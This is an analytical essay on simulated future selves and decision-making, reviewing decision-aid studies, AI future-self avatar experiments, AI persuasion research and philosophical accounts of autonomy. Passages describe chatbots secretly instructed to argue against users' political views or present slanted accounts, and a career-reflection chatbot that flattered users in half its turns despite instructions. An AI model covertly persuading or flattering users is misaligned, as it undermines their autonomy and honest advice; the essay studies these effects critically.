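Medicine has the closest existing practice to simulated futures. Patients often have to choose between conditions they have never been in. To help them choose according to their own values, doctors may give them a decision aid, which is a booklet, website or film that sets out the options. Video is the most common technology in digital decision aids for end-of-life dementia care, according to *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*.

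In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009) asked 200 patients aged 65 or over in the Boston area what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. They could choose life-prolonging care, which included resuscitation and intensive care; limited care, which included hospital treatment and antibiotics but not resuscitation; or comfort care, which only relieved symptoms. An interviewer read everyone a description of the disease. About half, selected at random, then watched a two-minute film of a woman who had it. She doesn't respond when people try to talk to her, and others push her in a wheelchair and feed her puréed food.

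| | Description only | Description and film |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their answer six weeks later | 29% | 6% |

The last row covers the 89% of each group whom the researchers reached by telephone. The film also taught viewers about the condition. On five true-or-false questions, such as whether patients can recognise relatives or feed themselves, viewers averaged 4.5 correct answers and the others 3.8. Both groups had improved on their earlier scores, but viewers had improved more.

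So part of the change seems to come from viewers being better informed, but the researchers didn't report whether the people who learned most were the ones who switched to comfort care. The rest may come from how viewers expected the illness to feel, and the film is a less reliable guide to that because it shows the woman from outside. A viewer who finds her condition unbearable to watch may conclude that it would be unbearable to live in, which doesn't follow. People already tend to overestimate how long bad events will affect them, and a film that shows a patient's losses but none of her better moments could add to that error.

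Volandes and colleagues had ten specialists review the film's design and content, and nobody directed or prompted the woman in it. But they acknowledge that anyone making a video can favour a point of view, and that they tested a film of only one patient. Volandes also filmed and edited it himself, helped conduct the interviews and made all the six-week calls, and he knew who had watched it.

*Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a review of research on resuscitation decisions, describes a later trial with a similar result. In 2016, El-Jawahri and other researchers studied 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. Among those who watched a six-minute film and received a checklist, 68% would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who only heard a description. The film group also scored higher on knowledge, 4.1 against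 3.0. The result is more relevant to real decisions because these patients already had the condition in question, but the checklist may have contributed to the difference.

### Other patients' stories

The film of the woman with dementia shows one case, but decision aids often include several. In 2001, Peter Ubel, Christopher Jepson and Jonathan Baron tested whether the mix of cases affects people's choices. They asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia to imagine having angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain. In *Communicating the Costs and Benefits of Medical Interventions*, Ubel describes bypass surgery as a major operation with a 75% chance of a cure, and balloon angioplasty as a procedure with a 50% chance that lets the patient go home within two days.

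All the jurors saw these cure rates, and most also read short testimonials from invented patients. The angioplasty testimonials were split evenly between successes and failures. For bypass surgery, some jurors read three successes and one failure, matching the 75% cure rate, while others read equal numbers of each.

| Testimonials about bypass surgery | Chose bypass, first study | Chose bypass, second study |
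|---|---|---|
| Three successes, one failure | 44% | 37% |
| Equal successes and failures | 30% | 34% |
| No testimonials about either treatment | not tested | 58% |

The mix of testimonials made a clear difference in the first study but not in the second, where the gap could easily have been due to chance. In the second study, jurors in both groups read four testimonials about bypass surgery. In the first, one group read four and the other only two, so the number of testimonials may have mattered as well as the mix.

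The last row suggests that even a representative set of stories can sway choices. Three successes in four matched the cure rate jurors already knew. If they had used the testimonials only as evidence about cure rates, about 58% should still have chosen surgery, but only 37% did. The stories may have made a failed operation easier to picture, or made jurors care more about avoiding one. Neither group's choice is clearly right, because a patient can reasonably accept a lower chance of a cure to avoid a major operation. A digital life model would present a few stories in proportion to how often such lives occur, but correct proportions may not be enough to make the stories neutral.

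In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) tested ways to make stories less influential, using the same choice with jurors and with travellers at Detroit's airport. When participants read the cure rates in ordinary sentences, 41% chose surgery after representative stories and 20% after unrepresentative ones. When a quiz and a pictograph (a picture that displays the rate) reinforced the cure rates, 38% and 44% chose surgery, respectively, and the difference was no longer significant. In a second study, a quiz alone made no difference, while a pictograph raised the share choosing surgery from 27% to 40%.

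Showing the cure rates more clearly also helps to identify what the stories had changed. It shouldn't affect how much people care about avoiding surgery, so if it removes the influence of the mix of stories, the mix probably affected choices by changing beliefs about the chances of success. An avatar that describes a brilliant medical career could appear beside a picture of a hundred medical students, coloured to show how many end up in each kind of post.

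Testimonials don't always change choices. In an internet survey about knee replacement, two testimonials that agreed had a strong effect, but a single testimonial had no significant effect. *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* describes an experiment with 200 women who imagined having early breast cancer. Half watched an hour-long film that included stories from 12 survivors, and the other half watched it without the stories. The stories affected the women's reasons for their decisions and how trustworthy and emotional they found the film, but not which treatment they preferred.

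The International Patient Decision Aids Standards, an expert collaboration that sets quality criteria for patient decision aids, has reviewed three times whether these tools should include personal stories. The third review, *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues, 2021), concluded that the evidence doesn't justify requiring them. Stories can improve knowledge and keep people's attention, but they can also bias and persuade people, which defeats the purpose of a decision aid.

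The guidance distinguishes stories by content. Outcome stories describe how a treatment turned out, and those written to persuade may be unsuitable when the medical evidence favours no option. Process stories describe how someone made the decision, and in one experiment they led people to spend longer looking for information. Experience stories describe what an illness or treatment is like, and left people feeling better informed. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* applies this approach to an aid for people with a genetic risk of cancer. The template's stories are optional and cover only the process of deciding. Its designers also worried that readers would be swayed by whichever storyteller they identified with most.

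A future-self avatar is almost an extreme case of what these designers were trying to avoid. Shaffer and colleagues report that stories tend to persuade more when they are told in the first person, use sound and pictures, and have a main character the audience identifies with. The avatar tells an outcome story with all these features. But their review also mentions a study in which experience stories reduced errors in affective forecasting when researchers aimed them at a particular mistake, but not when the stories were merely representative. A story about how a doctor spends an ordinary Tuesday might correct a user's forecast better than a summary of the doctor's whole career.

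### What stability over time shows

Volandes and colleagues treat the steadiness of the viewers' choices as a sign that these choices reflected their values more accurately. Some of the steadiness has a simpler cause. When nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer, two sets of answers will match often even if people reply at random in those proportions. The researchers therefore also report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

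κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of people who gave the same answer twice, and pₑ is the share expected to do so by chance. Among viewers, 94% repeated their answer, and the reported kappa of 0.79 implies that about 72% would have done so by chance. In the other group, 71% repeated their answer, about 56% would have done so by chance, and kappa was 0.35. The viewers' choices were much steadier even after correcting for chance.

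A plausible reason is that people who had only heard the description couldn't picture the disease, so many of them were half guessing and guessed differently the second time. If so, the film gave people something definite to have a preference about. But an unforgettable image would also produce steady answers, whether or not it was typical of the disease. Several other explanations could account equally well for a choice that lasts or one that fades.

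| What a film or simulation did | Choice some weeks later | Beliefs some weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Gave people accurate beliefs, which they remember | Still the new one | More accurate than at first |
| Gave people a false impression, which they keep | Still the new one | Less accurate than at first |
| Changed what people care about | Still the new one | Same as at first |
| Made one feature stand out for a while | Back to the old one | Same as at first |
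| Gave people accurate beliefs, which they forget | Back to the old one | Same as at first |

A single vivid case can have a lasting effect. Shaffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read a news report of one woman's serious allergic reaction to a medicine sold without a prescription. Over the next two weeks they used the medicine less than they had before, and they still intended to use it less in future. The comparison is with the same people's earlier behaviour, so something other than the news report may have caused the change. But one reaction is very little evidence about how safe a common medicine is, so the result is a clear reason not to assume that a lasting change is well informed.

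A choice that fades also doesn't prove that the influence was shallow. The investors in the field experiment may have lost interest in their future selves once they could no longer see the picture, which would suggest that the effect came from temporary salience. Or they may have understood their retirement needs correctly for a few weeks and then forgotten them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring beliefs straight after the session and again later. Volandes and colleagues report knowledge only for the day of the visit, so their trial can't show whether viewers who kept their choice also remembered the facts. To separate a lasting change of taste from a lasting impression of how an outcome would feel, researchers would also need to repeat the stipulated-outcome test.

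How long an effect lasts also matters less when people act on it at once. A householder who signs up for cable television may keep paying long after the effect of imagining evenings with it has faded, because cancelling takes effort. A student who must accept a place at medical school by Friday can commit years of her life to a preference that would have disappeared by the following month. If she uses a simulator at least a month before the deadline, she can reconsider when she is no longer looking at her simulated older face.

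## What AI-generated future selves did to people's decisions

Unlike an aged photograph, which may remind someone to save, a future-self avatar can discuss a specific choice with her, such as whether to go to medical school. The most direct evidence of how such a conversation affects a decision comes from an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented at the 2026 Augmented Humans conference.

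### The experiment

The researchers recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the decisions participants were weighing, 37% were about education, 26% about careers and 17% about moving. One participant was choosing between medical school and trading currencies full time, and another between law school and starting a family.

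The researchers then divided the participants at random into five groups. The 37 people in the control group thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready. The other four groups talked for seven to ten minutes to an avatar for the first option they had named (A), an avatar for the second (B), both avatars, or both and a third avatar for an option the AI had invented. Before and after, everyone said which option they preferred and answered questions about how torn they felt, how capable they felt of directing their own lives (their sense of agency) and how connected they felt to their future selves.

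Among people who met both avatars, 34.2% switched from one of their own options to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Among people who met three avatars, 20.0% chose the option the AI had invented, while 2.7% of the control group chose something other than their original two options. People who met a single avatar also moved towards its option more often than the control group did, but the differences were smaller.

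Talking with the avatars changed more people's stated choices than thinking alone did, but it had no comparable effect on how people felt about deciding. Among those who met only the avatar for option B, decisional conflict fell slightly and the sense of agency rose slightly, but the changes did not differ reliably between the five groups. Connection to the future self rose from 3.80 to 4.31 among people who met two avatars, and from 3.80 to 4.16 among people who only thought about their decision.

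### Checking the statistics

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which is simple enough to repeat from the percentages they published. In the two-avatar group, 13 of 38 people switched, and in the control group 4 of 37 did. That makes 17 switchers among 75 people. If the avatars made no difference, the probability that exactly k of the 17 would be in the avatar group is:

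P(k) = C(38, k) × C(37, 17 − k) / C(75, 17)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding up the probabilities for 13 or more gives 0.015, the published p-value. This test is one-sided because it counts only results in which the avatars increase switching. The more common two-sided test also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction and gives 0.026.

The table repeats the calculation for each comparison. The numbers of people are inferred from the percentages, and the recalculated values do not appear in the paper.

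| Change of preference | With avatars | Control | Published p | Recalculated, one-sided | Recalculated, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A, after meeting avatar A | 7 of 38 | 3 of 37 | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| To B, after meeting avatar B | 6 of 39 | 1 of 37 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Between A and B, after meeting both | 13 of 38 | 4 of 37 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| To B, after meeting both | 5 of 38 | 1 of 37 | 0.061 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
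| To a third option, after meeting three | 8 of 40 | 1 of 37 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The p-values for the two main results stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 even in a two-sided test. They would not fall below 0.01, the threshold after a strict correction for five comparisons. A one-sided test is reasonable if researchers commit to a direction in advance, but the paper doesn't describe its tests as one-sided.

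The paper's abstract says that single avatars "significantly increased" shifts towards the option they presented, but both published p-values are above 0.05. The results section describes the effects as marginally significant and suggests that a seven-minute conversation may be too short to produce a clearer one. The recalculated p-values are even higher, and for the option A avatar the difference could easily be due to chance.

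The paper also gives two figures for the share of the control group that moved to option B, 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. Only 2.7% can be right, because the group had 37 people, so one person is 2.7% and two are 5.4%. It also fits the total, since 8.1% moved to option A and 10.8% switched in all.

With groups this small, the size of every effect is very uncertain. The true increase in switching with two avatars could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percentage points, and the increase in choosing a third option from about 3 to 32. The paper describes the latter as a sevenfold rise, but only one person in the control group chose a third option. If one more had, the rise would have been less than fourfold and the two-sided p-value about 0.09.

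Poonsiriwong and colleagues also used a regression to predict who switched. In it, all four avatar groups, including those with one avatar, had a higher chance of switching. However, the model used more than 30 predictors for 192 people, and some predictors were answers participants gave after the conversation, which the avatars could have affected. The regression therefore adds little to the simple comparison of groups.

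### What may have caused the switching

An avatar for option A can win over only people who don't already prefer A. At the start, 107 participants favoured A, 77 favoured B and 8 favoured another option. If every group had this mix, about 17 people in the option A group and 23 in the option B group met an avatar for an option they didn't favour. Thirteen of these roughly 40 people (about 32%) switched to that option. In the two-avatar group, where everyone met at least one avatar for an option they didn't favour, the figure was 34%.

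On this rough estimate, people were about as likely to be drawn to the alternative whether or not they also met an avatar for their favourite. That would make sense if they had already pictured their favourite turning out well but had thought less about the alternative, so that a cheerful account of the alternative was newer to them and influenced them more. The paper gives starting preferences only for the whole sample, so a chance imbalance between the groups could change the estimate considerably.

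A larger difficulty is that the control group thought alone, while the others discussed their decision with an AI for at least seven minutes. Any conversation might have led more people to reconsider. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that he would have liked the control group to talk to a living person, as people usually do when they face a hard choice.

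A plain chatbot would be another useful comparison, because it could discuss the same options without an aged face, a cloned voice or a claim to have lived any of them. This experiment would have to be larger. If 20% of people switched after talking to the chatbot and 34% after talking to avatars, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

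Van Baal also doubts that the third option's popularity shows the AI had found something valuable. The AI might have reached people's deeper desires, he says, or manipulated them into following a bad path. Marketing research shows that companies can use novelty to attract people to worse options. People in the control group could also choose a third option, but they had to think of it themselves, and no happy older self described it to them. The experiment therefore can't separate the quality of the AI's idea from the effect of hearing any new idea presented attractively.

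Researchers could test whether the personal questionnaire matters by giving some participants a third option that the AI had devised for somebody else with a similar decision. If they chose it as often as other participants chose options devised for them, the questionnaire would have contributed little. Researchers could also give another group the AI's suggestion in one plain sentence, without an avatar. If that group chose it as often as people who saw the avatar, a simple list of ideas would widen people's choices with less risk of steering them.

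Every avatar also described a success. Anne Wilson, a social psychologist at Wilfrid Laurier University, told Science News that a chatbot could help people by making attainable goals easier to envision, but could hinder them if it reinforced unattainable fantasies. The experiment can't show which of these happened, because it didn't measure beliefs or basic preferences.

Participants' ratings weakly suggest that they attended mainly to what the avatars told them. On average, they rated the value of the avatars' reasoning about achievements and life satisfaction at 5.85 and what the avatars said about meaning at 5.70, compared with 5.33 for the realistic appearance and 5.01 for the emotional content. However, people are not always good judges of what has influenced them.

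It is also unclear how firmly the switchers held their new preferences. They reported weaker intentions to follow through than people who had not switched. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the switchers had recognised a better option but not yet settled on it. The switchers may equally have been giving a tentative answer just after a persuasive conversation. In the same regression, which held the other measures constant, switchers also tended to report a lower sense of agency afterwards. The researchers did not follow up with participants, and one of them, Pat Pataranutaporn, told Science News that it remains to be seen whether people stick with their choices.

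### The other Future You experiments

The same laboratory had earlier tested whether a simulated future self changes how people feel. In the first Future You study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues registered their plan in advance and analysed data from 344 people. Some exchanged messages with their simulated future self for 10 to 30 minutes. Others talked to a general chatbot, filled in the life-story questionnaire without a conversation, or answered only the before-and-after surveys. The table shows the average change on 7-point scales.

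| | Future self | General chatbot | Life-story questionnaire | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Connection to the future self | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

The later experiment on decisions had no comparison like the general chatbot. Feelings of being unmotivated fell almost as much in people who talked to the chatbot as in people who talked to their future selves, so much of that benefit probably came from having a conversation at all. Anxiety fell more with the future self, but the difference from the general chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. Only the gain in connection was clearly specific to the future self, and the questionnaire alone produced about half of that gain.

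The future self did not reliably improve optimism, self-esteem or how much people considered the consequences of their actions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that envisioning the future may not be enough to persuade people to pursue their goals. They did not ask participants to make any decisions, so the study can't show whether feeling closer to a future self makes people choose what it recommends.

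In December 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported a second study, in which 92 people talked for about seven minutes to either a neutral voice chatbot or a future self presented through text, voice alone or a full avatar. All three versions of the future self increased connection, hope and motivation more than the neutral chatbot did. The avatar made the future self slightly more vivid than text did, by 0.22 points, but the differences between the three formats were not significant.

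With about 23 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only very large differences between formats, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Still, the result shows that a future self can affect people through text alone, so someone who asks an ordinary chatbot to write as her older self might experience something similar.

The format seems to have affected what people talked about. Career concerns made up 52.6% of the themes in text conversations, while people who used voice or an avatar spent more of their time on existential questions. People who found the conversation more persuasive also gained more connection to their future selves, with a correlation of 0.39. Persuasive conversations may create the connection, or people who come to feel close to their future self may then find the conversation persuasive.

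These studies seem to conflict with the experiment on decisions, in which avatars increased connection no more than thinking alone did. The different control groups probably explain much of this. People who talk to a neutral chatbot have no particular reason to think about their later lives. People weighing two careers do, and an avatar may add little once they are already thinking about their future.

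### Covert and open persuasion

Experiments on political opinions are much larger and give some idea of how strongly AI can influence people. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

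Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Forty percent of its users never saw the message, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested topics to create more chances.

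The rarity of the persuasive messages does not explain the whole difference. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many of these messages as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may not be very persuasive. Users who received the covert messages also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

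A simulated future doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the user's decision, because she has come to discuss it. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is therefore more relevant. They asked people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some and evenly to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who talks to an avatar that describes only the successes of a medical career is in a similar position, since she chose the subject but may not know that the account is slanted.

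To compare these figures roughly with the results for single avatars, suppose people's leanings between two careers form a bell curve centred on indifference. A shift of 0.168 standard deviations would move about 7% of them from one side to the other, and a shift of 0.36 would move about 14%. In the avatar experiment, the one-avatar groups moved towards the option they were shown more often than the control group did, by about 10 and 13 percentage points. The avatar estimates are too imprecise to show whether a future self is more or less persuasive than an ordinary chatbot, but they are broadly consistent with the effect one slanted conversation can have.

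Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were better at changing people's opinions about British policies in text conversations than members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four former world champions. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, talking to an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

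The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

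An avatar that speaks presents facts more slowly than a page of text, so it may lose some of this advantage. But people who can't recognise false claims about public policy are unlikely to do better with claims about their own lives thirty years from now. A user could look up what doctors earn, but nobody can check whether she would have found medicine fulfilling.

Hackenburg and colleagues also followed people for longer than most studies of this kind. Among those they reached again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. If the influence of avatars fades in the same way, most people who switch career plans will later switch back, unless they have already acted. A change in policy opinion can fade easily because little in a person's life depends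 on it, but someone who has told her parents that she will become a doctor and started an application has new reasons to keep to that plan.

### Following an AI's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring action than studies that record only changes of opinion. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had a sample of 2,302 people that resembled the British population talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

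Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Because people act on many of a chatbot's suggestions even when they haven't come for help, the 16-point difference is a better measure of what discussing a problem added than the 75.6% alone. Among the subjects discussed, career advice had the lowest rate, at 64.8%, compared with 73.0% for health. People may be more cautious about careers, or may have had fewer chances to act on career advice in three weeks.

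The advice didn't make people's lives noticeably better. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, and the two groups didn't differ at the later survey. People who followed the advice did report greater gains in well-being than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who followed either kind of advice may already have been more ready to improve their lives.

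The share of people who followed the AI's advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when it had access to their details and answers. The increase was small, but an avatar draws on much more personal material and speaks as the user herself. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which fits van Baal's suspicion about the AI-invented option. But the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was, so surprise may not have been the cause.

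All these figures are self-reported. The researchers used AI to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and found that people reported following over 60% of even the weightier ones. This raises concern about life decisions, but the study can't show that people would leave a job or move abroad because a chatbot suggested it.

### A trial about career plans

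The closest randomised evidence on longer reflection about life choices points in a different direction. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed a trial in which young adults reflected on their careers for four days, either by answering questions in an online journal or by discussing nearly the same questions with a GPT-4o chatbot. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible and, a month later, were exploring a wider range of careers.

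The differences were small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation on most measures, but they show that an AI can influence a life choice without favouring any option. The results also resemble those of the avatar experiment, where more people changed their minds but held their new intentions weakly. Doubt may help some people, such as a student who chose medicine at 16 to please her parents, and only unsettle others, such as someone who has already thought carefully for a year.

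Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns to look for a reason. The journal asked people to make each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when they hesitated. People who faced more demands to decide reported more career doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. This link comes from 107 people and doesn't prove that pressure caused the doubt, since people who became less certain during the programme may have hesitated more and so received more demands.

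Political experiments therefore give a fair idea of how much a slanted conversation can immediately sway a user on a subject she has raised. They are a poor guide to what she will do afterwards, because a life choice affects her for years and involves other people, money and deadlines. The career trial was about a life choice, but it used neither avatars nor happy endings. None of these studies followed people until they had enrolled, moved or taken a job and then compared how their lives went.

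### Four principles for designers

Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw four design principles from their experiment. Designers should show avatars for several options by default, and tell users if they show only one. They should present each future as a possibility, with regular reminders that it isn't a prediction. Users should be able to correct an avatar that seems wrong, ask for a new one or edit its story. An avatar should support the user's own reflection instead of acting as an adviser.

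A system with a single avatar could steer everyone the same way, so it is sensible to show several options. But the experiment gives little reason to think that doing so makes each user safer. More than a third of those who met both avatars switched after hearing two success stories. A system that tells only success stories can mislead people about every option, even if it treats the options equally.

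Reminding people that they are hearing from an AI is honest, but it may not reduce the AI's influence much. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that their advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution, and three quarters still reported following it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

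Corrections would help where the user knows more than the system does, such as when she tells the avatar that she hates living in cities. She can't correct its account of a profession she has never entered. If she edits the story to suit herself, the avatar may also become a more convincing version of what she already hoped for.

The principle of supporting reflection relies partly on the finding that people who started with a stronger sense of agency were more likely to switch, but this finding narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Supporting reflection is still a reasonable aim, though harder to achieve than it sounds. In the career trial, the designers told the chatbot not to validate everything automatically and to ask gently challenging questions. But it praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, while reliably following rules that were easy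 to check, such as a limit on reply length.

Nepal and colleagues therefore advise designers to write rules they can check against transcripts, and then to check them. One rule for a future-self avatar could be to ask the user at most once which path she prefers, and to accept "I don't know yet" as an answer.

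## When a changed preference is still a person's own

None of the experiments with future-self avatars measured whether users came to care about different things. Suppose such a change did occur, and the woman choosing between medicine and engineering now gives more weight to status than she used to. Whether that preference is her own depends on what makes any preference a person's own, which philosophers have debated for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

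A change in what someone wants isn't bad in itself. Schools try to give children new interests, and people pick up tastes from their friends. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness and has no time for jokes but would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending more time with his friend Gail will gradually move his preferences towards hers. Few people would advise him to avoid her. To set a standard for when a changed preference is still a person's own, we have to explain whether and how an avatar that talks up prestige for ten minutes differs from Gail.

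### Wanting to want it

In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a desire is a person's own if she would, on reflection, want to have it. A smoker may crave a cigarette (a first-order desire) and wish she didn't (a second-order desire). Because she rejects the craving, it is in one sense not hers. By this standard, the woman's new interest in status is her own if she is content to be someone who cares about it.

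Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) raises two difficulties with relying on second-order desires. They often change along with first-order ones, so a session that makes a woman care about status may also make her content to care about it. It is also unclear why second-order desires should take priority when the two conflict. In his book, Pettigrew compares a person with such a conflict to someone who believes the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. That person has to change at least one of these views, but logic doesn't determine which. Similarly, a woman who wants status and wishes she didn't could decide that the wish is the mistake, perhaps because it is snobbery she learned from her parents.

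Frankfurt later emphasised wholeheartedness, a settled state in which the person has no remaining wish to be otherwise. This removes the need for third- and fourth-order desires, but a good salesman can produce the same state in a customer. Dworkin handles this problem better by requiring the person's reflection to be independent, which it isn't if hypnosis or manipulation produced it. But then judging whether a desire is a person's own requires knowing how she came to have it, as well as what she wants now.

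### Learning where a desire came from

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argued that whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it developed. It is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may be inhibiting it. If the woman learns that developers told the model to write only successes, and realises that she would have resisted her new enthusiasm for medicine if she had known, then the enthusiasm is not her own by Christman's test.

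An adult violinist may resent the father who forced her to practise for three hours a day and still love the violin. She resisted the process, but it seems wrong to tell her that the love isn't hers. Christman's later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), allows that the love is hers, because she is alienated from her father's methods but not from the violin. The test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire itself when she reflected on its history, and whether she would feel the same on other occasions.

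Pettigrew uses a harder case to argue against a test that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein devised for nudges. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice that makes people more likely to pick a particular option. The test asks whether people would be happy afterward that they had been nudged. In his example, a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child gives in after his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that, when the government reveals its methods, he says he is glad it used them.

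He would probably pass Christman's later test too. A defender of Christman could answer that the campaign had disabled his ability to reflect. That may be true of the day he agreed to adopt, but he has had years to think clearly since. Most plausibly, his love for the child is his own and the government still wronged him. If so, the designers of a simulator can't show that they did nothing wrong by pointing to users who are at peace with their new preferences.

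The example also suggests asking before the person acts on the new preference. A man who has already adopted a child has a powerful reason not to wish the past undone, while someone who has talked to an avatar but hasn't yet enrolled anywhere does not. A developer who wanted an informative answer would show the user the model's instructions and the company's sources of income after the session and well before her deadline.

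### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive. They arise when people unconsciously lower their opinion of what they can't have, which spares them the frustration of wanting it. He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately tries to want what is within reach.

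A simulator could encourage this kind of adaptation. In Adrian Camilleri's research, a chatbot advised people with lower incomes to take fewer risks. If a simulator shows a young woman from a poor family only modest, secure futures, she may stop wanting to be a surgeon and feel content. On Elster's account, she could learn little from her contentment about whether surgery would have suited her.

But adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to a loss, and it would be insulting to tell her that the love isn't real. Elster's distinction separates her from the fox. She values teaching more than she did and can still admit that performing was wonderful, whereas the fox has to believe that the grapes were never worth having. A simulator could test for this difference by showing the young woman a realistic surgical career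 and the grants that would pay for it. If she stops preferring the modest job once surgery seems possible, that preference was probably adaptive.

On relational accounts, autonomy also depends partly on a person's relationships and social position. In Marina Oshana's demanding version, someone who lives under another person's control isn't autonomous, even if she welcomes the arrangement on reflection. Critics object that this denies autonomy to a nun who has thoughtfully chosen obedience, and that it gives outsiders a reason to overrule her. In Andrea Westlund's more modest version, a person need only be ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them, which a nun can do.

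Westlund's version is useful because an avatar built from the user's hopes and speaking in her voice is unlikely to challenge her, while her cousin or a working doctor might. If she can explain to them why status now matters to her, without just repeating what the avatar told her, she has better grounds for regarding the preference as her own.

### Why being glad afterwards settles little

An avatar speaks as someone who has already made the choice, and perhaps the most persuasive thing it can tell the user is that it is glad it did. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines this kind of appeal. People reason this way all the time, often rightly. In one example, Harman decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she will be glad tomorrow that she did.

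She then considers a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has the child, she will love him and be glad that he exists, even if she recognises that her life would have gone much better had she waited. That gladness will be reasonable, but she should still wait.

Harman explains what goes wrong by identifying a principle the reasoning seems to depend on, which she calls Reflection for Desires. On this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later prefer it, that the preference will be reasonable, and that she will be in no worse a position to judge. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a later self with more evidence can serve as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, and that changes, so the mother has a reason to be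 glad, which she did not have as a girl.

A change of character can have the same effect as a new attachment. In another of Harman's examples, a person who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army would make her tough and respectful of authority, and she would come to value those traits. Harman denies that this gives her a good reason to join.

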